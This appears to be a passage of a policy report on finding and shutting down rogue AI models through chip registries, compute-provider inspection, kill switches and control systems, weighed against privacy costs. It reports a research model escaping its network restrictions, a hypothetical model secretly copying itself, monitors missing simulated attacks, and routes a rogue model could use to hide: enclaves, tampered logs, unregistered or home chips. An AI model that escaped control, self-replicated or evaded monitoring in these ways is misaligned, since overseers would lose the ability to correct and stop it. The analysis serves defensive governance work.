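General access to customers' computing jobs would also expose the data of everyone whose information passes through them. A hospital's rented server may hold patients' records, for example, and an inspector looking for a rogue model could hardly avoid seeing some of them. Heim and colleagues consider such access unacceptable. They note that providers' terms of service normally allow staff to look at customers' data only with permission, when the law compels it, or when necessary to keep the machines working.

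A provider can inspect servers rented under a false identity if it has the right to look, and an owner with the same right can inspect computers that are being used without permission. A developer can inspect its own datacenter whenever it likes. An inspector would usually need the owner's consent or a warrant to examine privately owned hardware, and would first have to know which building it is in.

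Technical barriers can also stop an inspector. Many modern chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where code can run without the machine's owner being able to read it. Providers offer this to customers who handle confidential data, such as banks. A rogue model could rent such a machine to keep the provider from reading its code.

Heim and colleagues hope to use the same technology to make inspection less intrusive. The chip could issue a signed statement about a job, such as which safety test a customer ran on a model and its result, without revealing anything else. The method was not ready for general use when they wrote. If it were, a provider could require proof that each customer was running a permitted model. This would help against stolen weights, but a rogue copy of a permitted open-weight model would still pass the check.

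An inspector who sees everything a model does may still misjudge the model, because many companies ask their agents to send emails, trade and rent servers. The inspector would have to find out whether a person had asked for this activity, and might learn more by calling the customer than by reading more of the model's output.

### What the law requires in late 2026

On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a customer identification rule for American companies that rent out servers and for their foreign resellers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), these companies would have had to verify and report on their foreign customers. They would also have had to report certain transactions in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model.

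The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as a proposal in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a company's guide from 2026, still describes the final version as forthcoming and says providers will have a year to comply once it appears. President Trump rescinded one of the two presidential orders behind the rule, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The guide also says that by January 2026 the Commerce Department had made customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced chips.

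Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have been of limited use against a model already running. The AI reports would have covered only training, and the identity checks only foreign customers, so a model using an American's identity might have escaped both. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage.

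State laws on AI incidents apply to developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has required large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027. These laws could bring an incident like OpenAI's to a government's attention sooner. But a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and the laws don't require compute providers to look for rogue models among their customers.

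The European Union's position is similar. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Separate EU energy rules, which Heim and colleagues describe, require operators of datacenters with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report figures such as installed power, energy use and the amount of data going in and out. That threshold is much lower than the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but the figures are for the whole site and don't identify customers.

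Providers may keep most of the records that would help to find a rogue model, and often do for business reasons, but these rules don't require them to search the records for one. A provider that found something suspicious could close the account under its terms of service, but it might not tell other providers, and the model could open an account with one of them.

### Weak security at smaller providers

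Much of the market for AI chips now belongs to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting them out and are mostly much smaller than Amazon or Google. In 2026 Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. According to MindStudio, he predicted that the next agents to escape human control will try to seize a neocloud's chips and use them to multiply. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security substantially, and companies with strong security models to help them.

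Tests support the first part of his warning. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes checks that the research firm SemiAnalysis made at 25 chip-rental companies between April and July. The firm looked only for publicly known flaws, some of them more than three years old. At some companies it could see information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case it could run commands on another customer's machine, which it demonstrated using two accounts of its own. The companies have since fixed the flaws.

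The second part of the warning is a forecast with less evidence behind it. Air and colleagues showed that agents can copy a model onto a poorly defended server when told to, but nobody has reported agents doing this at a neocloud on their own initiative. Nanos and colleagues looked for signs that AI had transformed cybersecurity in general and found no change in most of the statistics they examined. Their case against the neoclouds is based on old software and careless settings, which human criminals could exploit just as well.

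Smaller providers may also keep poorer records. A talk at the security conference fwd:cloudsec, *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds* (2026), warned that audit trails, the records of who did what on a system, "aren't a given" at these companies. The speaker asked whether a customer who gives an AI agent an access key could tell afterwards which actions were the agent's. If the customer can't, an investigator looking for a rogue agent probably can't either.

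Good security can reduce what a provider sees, though. Leading AI developers that rent from neoclouds generally insist on having whole machines to themselves and give the provider's staff little access to them. This protects the model weights from theft and from other customers' carelessness, but it also means the provider can see little more than invoices, power readings and network traffic. A rogue model with enough money could ask for the same terms.

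An agent that took over a provider's management systems would be harder to find than one that rented a server, because it might be able to alter the accounts and logs that investigators rely on. Records kept elsewhere, such as a victim's security logs, would then be the best evidence.

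## How control of chips and sites can still limit a deployed model

Knowing where AI chips are can help against a misaligned model even if nobody knows which chips it is using. A government could limit what developers train, or watch for a rogue model trying to train a stronger one. It could also order the owners of known chips to search them or switch them off.

### Limits on training

Developers must train a model before anyone can use it, so if an agreement stops them from training models above a certain level of ability, no rogue copies of such models will exist. This is the best argument for facility detection as a defence against rogue AI. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to regulate development partly for the same reason.

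The argument doesn't apply to models that already exist. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and no later agreement could recall the copies people have downloaded. A government could order a company to delete a closed model, but that wouldn't remove a stolen copy. Existing models can also become more dangerous after a limit takes effect, because people can fine-tune them or give them better tools without a large site.

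A limit on computing power also cannot single out misaligned models, since a misaligned model takes no more computing to train than an aligned one of the same size. The models that attacked outside organisations in 2026 came from companies that train openly, so finding those companies' datacenters would not have prevented the attacks. A limit on training would have prevented the attacks only if it had been low enough to rule out those models and had taken effect before the companies trained them.

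### Whether a rogue model would train a successor

A rogue model needs only a server or two to keep running. To get a much more capable successor, it may have to train one, which takes far more chips. Heim and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The table shows how long the same run would take on servers of eight H100s, assuming they work together as well as they would in one datacenter.

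| Servers | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 1,850 years |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | about 22 months |
| 20,000 | 160,000 | about 5 weeks |

A rogue model that used a thousand servers to train a successor would probably fall behind the leading developers long before it finished. With 20,000 servers it could finish quickly, but it would need 240 MW of power and fast connections between the chips. Compute providers would have a good chance of noticing a run that large, because usage records and workload classification work best on large training jobs.

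A misaligned model might also decide not to train anything. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model, LLM-X, whose developer has set it to automate AI research. LLM-X secretly starts copying itself over the internet instead. According to the essay, it would do this only if it had concluded that designing a successor was too risky. A successor might not share its aims, so LLM-X would have to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI the aims its maker intends) without its developer noticing. If that problem is still hard, fleeing may be the better choice.

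"Only" is too strong, since a model could escape first and train a successor later. But the essay gives a reason to doubt that every rogue model would attempt a training run.

A rogue model could also gain ability in less conspicuous ways, such as fine-tuning itself lightly or writing better software for its agents. It could steal or download a newer model, though again the new model might not share its aims. A misaligned model inside an AI company could try to influence the company's next training run. That run would be lawful and at a known site, so detecting the facility would reveal nothing new. Full escape is still hypothetical, so nobody knows which of these a rogue model would choose.

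### What a chip registry adds

A chip registry records where advanced AI chips are and who holds them. It gives investigators looking for a rogue model a list of sites, so they can ask each operator to check its own records. Without a registry, they don't know how many places they have to search.

Much of the list would be easy to compile, because most leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. Orders to the five largest owners would cover about 71% of the world's AI computing power.

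MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a much more complete registry. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or 15,840 trillion operations a second. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor the registered clusters. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, which would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory.

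These limits are meant to prevent secret training, but they would also affect where a finished model could run. A privately owned server with eight H100s has half the permitted computing power and memory, so it could run a trillion-parameter model without being registered. The same server in a commercial datacenter would be part of a much larger registered cluster. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 GB, so without further compression the model would not fit on any unregistered cluster.

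A registry goes out of date when owners move or sell chips. Inspectors could visit and count them, but chips could also help to prove where they are:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time gives an upper limit on the distance:

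greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer, unless somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it elsewhere. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. The method is better for detecting that a chip has left a country than for finding the building it is in, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

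### How a remote shutdown would work

The simplest way to shut down a deployed model is to order its operator to close an account or cut the power. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a model shut down after certain incidents. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the bill was still in committee.

A government could also build the shutdown into the chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with a valid "operating license". If licences ran for a fixed period, a regulator could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A rogue model might keep running for a month after the refusal if licences lasted 30 days. One-day licences would stop it by the next day, but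 a day-long failure of the licensing service would then stop every lawful user's chips too.

The think tank says that versions of this technology already exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also suggests that countries with access to the chips coordinate so that all the most advanced chips include the mechanism.

A server that loses power still has the model's files on its disks, so operators must erase or replace the disks before reconnecting it. If the model has copies in several datacenters and operators clean one at a time, a copy in another may break back in. They would therefore have to isolate every suspect site at once, which would interrupt hospitals, banks and everyone else using those sites. A provider that knows which account the model is using can avoid nearly all of this disruption.

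Some chips would escape both the registry and the shutdown:

- **Older chips.** Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a rule for new chips would not add licensing hardware to those. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, they will make up only a ninth of it by the end of 2027, but they would still be enough for 2.5 million servers of eight.
- **Consumer chips.** Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four rented machines in Palisade's experiment, is small enough for a high-end home graphics card. To cover it, a registry would have to include computers that people keep at home, which would make the civil-liberties objections to chip rules much stronger.
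- **Smuggled chips.** A location check can reveal that a registered chip has stopped answering, but it can't find the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures leave between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips without a known owner.

### OpenAI's 35-second stop

The best-documented shutdown system belongs to OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement published on November 18, 2026, the company says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks jobs on the company's research computers and carries out these halts.

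凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a monitoring model checks another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

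This is fast, since a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce at most 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds. But OpenAI has had a shutdown fail before. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

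Control Room can stop a job only if the job requires permission from OpenAI's software. It therefore can't stop a stolen copy of the weights on a rented server, an open-weight model, or another company's model. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which the company runs on a separate system with its own shutdown procedures. Even if OpenAI could stop everything it runs, most of the world's AI chips would be unaffected, because Epoch AI estimates that the company used only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

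Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. If an agent has started a program on someone else's machine, the program may keep running after the agent stops.

Stopping a deployed model also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tried its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks on every try and caught only eight every time.

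### Training spread over many small sites

Facility detection would be less useful, even for its main purpose, if developers no longer needed large sites for training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to train without a large site: distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips in several distant places, and decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

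Both usually rely on data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data and regularly combines its changes with those of the other sites. Traditionally, the copies exchange results so often that the chips need extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer, which often cuts the communication needed by a factor of about 500.

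A model with 10 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 20 GB. Sending one copy over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If the sites had to send a copy every few seconds, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. The volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet combined their results once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 160-second wait would take up only about 7% of the time.

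Leading developers have trained individual models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across several datacenters. Training over ordinary internet connections has produced much smaller models, which did worse on tests than others of their size. Kryś and colleagues stress that new methods for distributed training change where the chips can be but do not reduce how many a developer needs.

MIRI examined whether a developer could use these methods to break its proposed agreement. The agreement already prohibited connecting small clusters for training, and it treated chips as one cluster if the connections between them exceeded 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter. MIRI had assumed that training over slower connections was impractical. But a developer could secretly collect thousands of chips, keep each group below the registration limit,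 and deny everything if inspectors found one of the groups.

To see how well this would work, a MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator that extends their results to larger scales. This work led to the memory limit of 1,280 GB, which closes a gap left by a limit on speed alone. For example, the 80 GB version of Nvidia's older A100 chip has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed. A secret site could hold 50 of these A100s under the speed limit alone, but only 16 under the memory limit.

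MIRI found that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The developer would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician might report the operation, and the agreement would protect and reward those who did. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence of the others.

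MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered. That seems reasonable for a leading model, but it assumes that countries have already agreed to locate and track most of the world's chips. It also relies on a simulation of training at scales nobody has tried. Without the agreement, a developer could put the chips in ordinary datacenters of a few megawatts each and would need far fewer sites.

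### Training that consists largely of inference

After pre-training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and in its description of Control Room, OpenAI includes the attempts its agents make for training among its "research inference" jobs.

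This kind of training is easier to spread out because servers in different places can produce attempts independently and send only the results to the machines that update the weights. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect training after the pre-training stage to suit scattered chips particularly well. There is little proof yet that it works well at scale. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that volunteers trained this way, seemed to do worse than its starting model in one set of tests, though the scattered chips may not have been the cause.

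A rogue model could use the same approach to improve itself. Most of its servers would be doing inference, so a workload classifier might correctly label them "not training". The successor argument is strongest if the rogue model pre-trains a new model from scratch, and much weaker if it only improves its own skill at something such as breaking into computers.

### Leading models that need less computing

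Efficient training methods weaken every rule based on the size of a training run. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the operations used had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

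This affects legal controls as well as satellite detection, because most of these models would have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations set by the United States' AI Diffusion Framework.

A training run of exactly 10^26 operations would still be visible from outside. It would use 60,000 H100s for 90 days, drawing 90 MW at 1.5 kW per chip, and satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 MW. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, the run would need 6,000 H100s for the same 90 days. They would draw 9 MW, just below the level for reliable detection.

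backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking computing power. The post gives the example of Plan A, a proposed pause under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. This was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less computing than Plan A assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that the pause could not last as long.

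A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. Kaplan said "most," so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and Nesov guesses that one of them used about three times that many. By his estimate, newer methods would let a developer match that model with about 10^26. Kaplan's statement doesn't establish how much computing the dangerous abilities need, which is what matters for an agreement. But each improvement in methods lowers that amount, so any fixed threshold will eventually be too high.

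Developers are considering other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan discusses this measure's advantages and drawbacks. Outside monitors would need access to the model to measure the loss.

### If copies are already widespread

A registry works well against a few copies and badly against many. Suppose it covers 99% of the chips that could run a model, and the copies are spread at random. The chance that every copy is on a registered chip is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each copy:

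| Copies | Chance that the registry covers all of them | Copies expected outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

By seeking out unregistered chips, a capable model would end up on them more often than it would by chance. So once it has spread widely, even an excellent registry is likely to leave some copies running.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do in the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and is an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. It covers only technical measures that could have global reach and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

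The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. This creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long. But a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field inside by a factor of ten, and the construction of large datacenters may shield them especially well.

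Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The explosions would also need to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. They could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If the targets are known, cutting the power to a datacenter or region would probably be better. A chip registry could help identify those targets.

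Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful, because financial systems, public safety and industrial controls depend on it. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
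- **Disabling the name system.** Computers look up the numerical address of a website through a system that depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organisations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without the root servers, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

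Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other measures but highly speculative. Restrictions that kept a hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win. But the hunter could have whole datacenters to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever chips it could find.

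None of these options is reliable, so Vermeer prioritizes prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis. Governments have had some practice responding to one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which a simulated committee of senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Whether a shutdown could be complete

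People disagree about whether anyone could completely shut down a rogue model after it escaped. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible".

Optimists point out that a rogue model has to run somewhere. A compute provider can close an account whenever it has a good reason, and governments already have experience with botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Banks and card companies could stop payments. Kryś and colleagues add that even an open-weight model needs specialised chips to run at scale. Most of those chips are in large clusters, and most people could not afford them.

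Pessimists reply that closing one account doesn't remove the other copies. Axios notes that a capable AI system can run across many computers, so there is no single machine to shut off. A rogue model could keep backups on home computers or find people willing to help it. It could also rent servers through a company that pays its bills and breaks no obvious law, and the provider might hesitate to cut off such a customer. Kryś and colleagues warn that if people build networks in which scattered machines run a model together without central control, there may be no obvious place to intervene.

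Governments and providers could probably remove a large deployment from commercial datacenters, because it needs many chips and most of those have known owners. Finding a single copy on a private server would be much harder, and that copy could try to spread again. If every copy made another each hour, roughly the pace in Palisade's experiment, one would become about 1,000 in ten hours. Regrowth would probably be far slower on real servers, which are harder to break into than those in the experiment. Defenders might be able to keep the number of copies small by removing them faster than new ones appear.

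Whether limiting a deployed model to a small number of copies is enough depends on what those copies can do. Ten servers with eight H100s each could run hundreds of agents. That might be a manageable criminal nuisance with today's models but a much greater danger with later ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing power grew 2.6 times. The same amount of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

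## Judging the claim that no mass surveillance is needed

People who propose controls on AI chips often insist that their plans don't require mass surveillance. They are mostly right about those plans, which are meant to prevent dangerous training. Their claim applies much less to a rogue model that already exists, because a government that wanted to find every copy might have to watch many computers.

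### What the claim's authors promise

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay at Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A, the pause that the forecasting group AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China. Critics had called the plan's chip rules Orwellian, so Alexander lists the rules. Chip factories, companies that buy the chips and datacenters that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Datacenters that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either country could halt the chips remotely.

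Alexander compares this to how the United States controls medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and most other people hardly notice. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying they are to be in.

People would keep their phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to limit it, or manufacturers might have to redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI.

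All of this concerns training. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but Alexander stresses that nobody would check people's computers for old ones. This protects privacy but leaves Plan A with no way to find a rogue copy of an old model. The remote halt could stop a model running on a registered chip only after somebody had identified the chip.

MIRI's page *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* (2025) answers, "By acting soon." The page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Only a few manufacturers make chips suitable for training advanced AI, and they rely on a single Dutch company, ASML, for some of the key technology. Governments could therefore close some enormous datacenters and cut off the supply of new chips without most people noticing. MIRI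 warns that this will become harder as companies build more factories.

That answer is about training too. A copy of a finished model on a private server would keep running after the large datacenters closed. MIRI's other answers on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also show that its position is stricter than the first one suggests. It wants to limit how many advanced AI chips individuals can own, and it wants to ban some research because further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superhuman AI. It doesn't believe a monitoring regime can last forever.

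Some defenders of chip controls have denied since at least 2023 that anyone is proposing a global surveillance state. They argue that governments could track advanced chips as they track other controlled goods, and get a warrant if somebody seemed to be collecting too many. Critics reply that watching datacenters will fail if developers learn to train models over the internet, and that governments will then expand their monitoring. They also doubt that a government would choose the version of the technology that best protects privacy. The defenders concede that people may one day have to choose between restricting ordinary computers and letting anyone train a dangerous model. Neither side in this exchange discussed how to find a model that had already escaped.

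### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear safeguards show that inspectors can watch a dangerous technology without watching whole populations. The US Department of Energy (2021) describes safeguards as technical measures for verifying that a state has accounted for its nuclear material and has not diverted it to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them through inspections, measurements and records of material. It also routinely uses commercial satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan its visits, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*. The IAEA says almost 850 people do this work, covering more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

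Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium. Enrichment plants turn uranium into fuel or bomb material, and datacenters full of chips turn data into models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor either. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on one company, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border.

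The number of datacenters to inspect for training looks manageable. Scher and Thiergart counted about 500 datacenters above 10 MW in 2024, fewer than the sites the IAEA already covers. There are probably more now, but an inspectorate similar in size to the IAEA's could plausibly visit them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model is finished, because copying the model requires no more training. A state that has built one bomb needs more uranium or plutonium to build another, so it must get past the inspectors again. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Knowing how a bomb works is often not enough to build one, but somebody with published weights and moderate expertise can use the model without paying to train it.

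Each copy still needs chips to run on, and in principle inspectors could watch those. But the chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill about 2.5 million servers of eight. If every server stood in its own building, an inspectorate with the IAEA's ratio of staff to locations would need about 1.6 million people:

2.5 million × 850 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 1.6 million

Most servers share buildings, so the true number would be far smaller. But an inspector who counted the chips in a large datacenter still wouldn't know which of its thousands of servers held a rogue model.

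Nuclear safeguards are also better at verifying declared material than at finding undeclared material, and a rogue model would be undeclared from the start. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 61 states the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

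Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons disagree about how much of it is valid. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that controls on computing power can limit who builds the most advanced models, but think that very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release. They also note that a nuclear power station can run without the processes unique to bomb-making, while the same AI system might help one person find a medicine and another make a neurotoxin. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects more of the comparison, arguing that AI has no real equivalent of enriched uranium because smugglers already move advanced chips, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. This argument seems too strong for the largest training projects, which are still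 few and conspicuous, but it is more convincing for models that are a year or two behind.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why this difference matters for privacy. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The cost of reaching a given level of AI ability does fall similarly. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A scheme to control a fixed level of ability would therefore have to monitor more and more people.

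### A scale of intrusion

The word "surveillance" covers measures that differ enormously. The table orders them by how far they reach into people's affairs.

| What somebody watches | Whose affairs it reveals | What it offers against a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Datacenter owners | A list of places to search |
| Chips | Everyone who owns AI chips | A fuller list, with names |
| Identities of large customers | A small number of companies | Very little, because one server is far below the threshold |
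| Measurements of jobs | All of a provider's customers | Signs that a machine is doing something unexpected |
| Content of jobs | Customers and everyone whose data they hold | The model's actions, and perhaps its aims |
| Every personal device | Nearly everyone | Small models on home computers |

Monitoring measures differ in how much they reveal about each person and how many people they cover. A warrant to search one rented server can reveal a great deal about one customer. A provider that records the power use of every server learns little about each customer but covers thousands of people whom nobody suspects. This still isn't mass surveillance, because most people don't rent AI servers. Watching every personal device is the only measure that clearly qualifies, though reading all the conversations on a popular AI service comes close.

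The next table gives the lowest level that would help in each of the five situations where a misaligned model could run. A level helps if it gives somebody a good reason to examine a particular machine, account or model.

| Where the model runs | Lowest useful level | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own datacenter | Content, but only of the developer's own jobs | Yes |
| A normal commercial service | Content, or at least the commands that agents send | Only with the company's records |
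| Servers rented under a false or borrowed identity | Identities of small customers too, combined with a victim's report | Only with provider records, and not for a model that harms nobody visibly |
| Stolen computing time | Measurements of jobs | Yes, if owners check their own machines or bills |
| Privately owned hardware | Chips for a server, every personal device for a small model | Partly for servers, no for home computers |

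The developer's own datacenter needs the deepest monitoring and raises the fewest privacy problems. The developer is reading its own model's work there, so the records are mostly about its staff and its tests. The difficulty is getting someone to read the records and act on them. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let a suspicious run continue.

Similar records in a commercial service contain customers' conversations. Alexander argues that people already live with this kind of monitoring. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Plan A would reduce such monitoring by requiring "zero data retention" in consumer AI services.

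But deleting the records would also rule out searches like the one in which Anthropic found an intrusion seven months after it happened. A service might do better to keep the commands its agents send to other computers and delete the rest, since a person's conversation about an illness is of little use in finding an agent that breaks into servers.

The checks that people usually propose for rented servers have thresholds far too high to cover a single server. Sastry and colleagues calculated that the customer identification planned under Executive Order 14110 would have applied to purchases of at least $100 million. At the earlier rough price of $15,000 per chip per year, an eight-chip server costs $120,000 a year, so the threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 800 to include it.

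Even then, the records would help mainly after a victim had reported an attack. To find a model that did paid work and attacked nobody, providers would have to read every customer's jobs. So the claim that no mass surveillance is needed fails for such a model on rented servers, unless people are willing to leave the model alone until it causes trouble.

Stolen computing time is an easier case, because owners who check their own machines don't intrude on anyone else. If they don't check, better security would be a more sensible remedy than surveillance.

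Privately owned hardware is the hardest case. A registry with a lower limit than MIRI's would give investigators the name and address of anyone with a server of eight H100s, but they would still need a reason to visit. Finding a model on a home graphics card before it did any harm would require inspecting personal computers or making them report what they were running, which is the spyware that MIRI hopes to avoid.

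### What civil liberties could lose

Even the milder levels of monitoring have risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on computing could reveal trade secrets and private information, and that a central store of such reports would attract spies. A government with authority over computing power could use it to suppress dissent, and powerful companies could try to use the rules against their competitors. Sastry and colleagues also warn that attackers, including misaligned AI systems, could hijack a mechanism for switching chips off.

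The proposed safeguards would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale AI computing from the rules. The law would limit what information regulators can request and let courts review their decisions, and regulators would reconsider their thresholds at least once a year.

These limits are sensible, but excluding small-scale computing leaves out many of the machines that could run a few rogue copies. Sastry and colleagues accept this and conclude that controls on computing power can't reliably reach models that need little of it. A government could extend the controls to small machines, but that would remove the safeguard that makes the controls tolerable.

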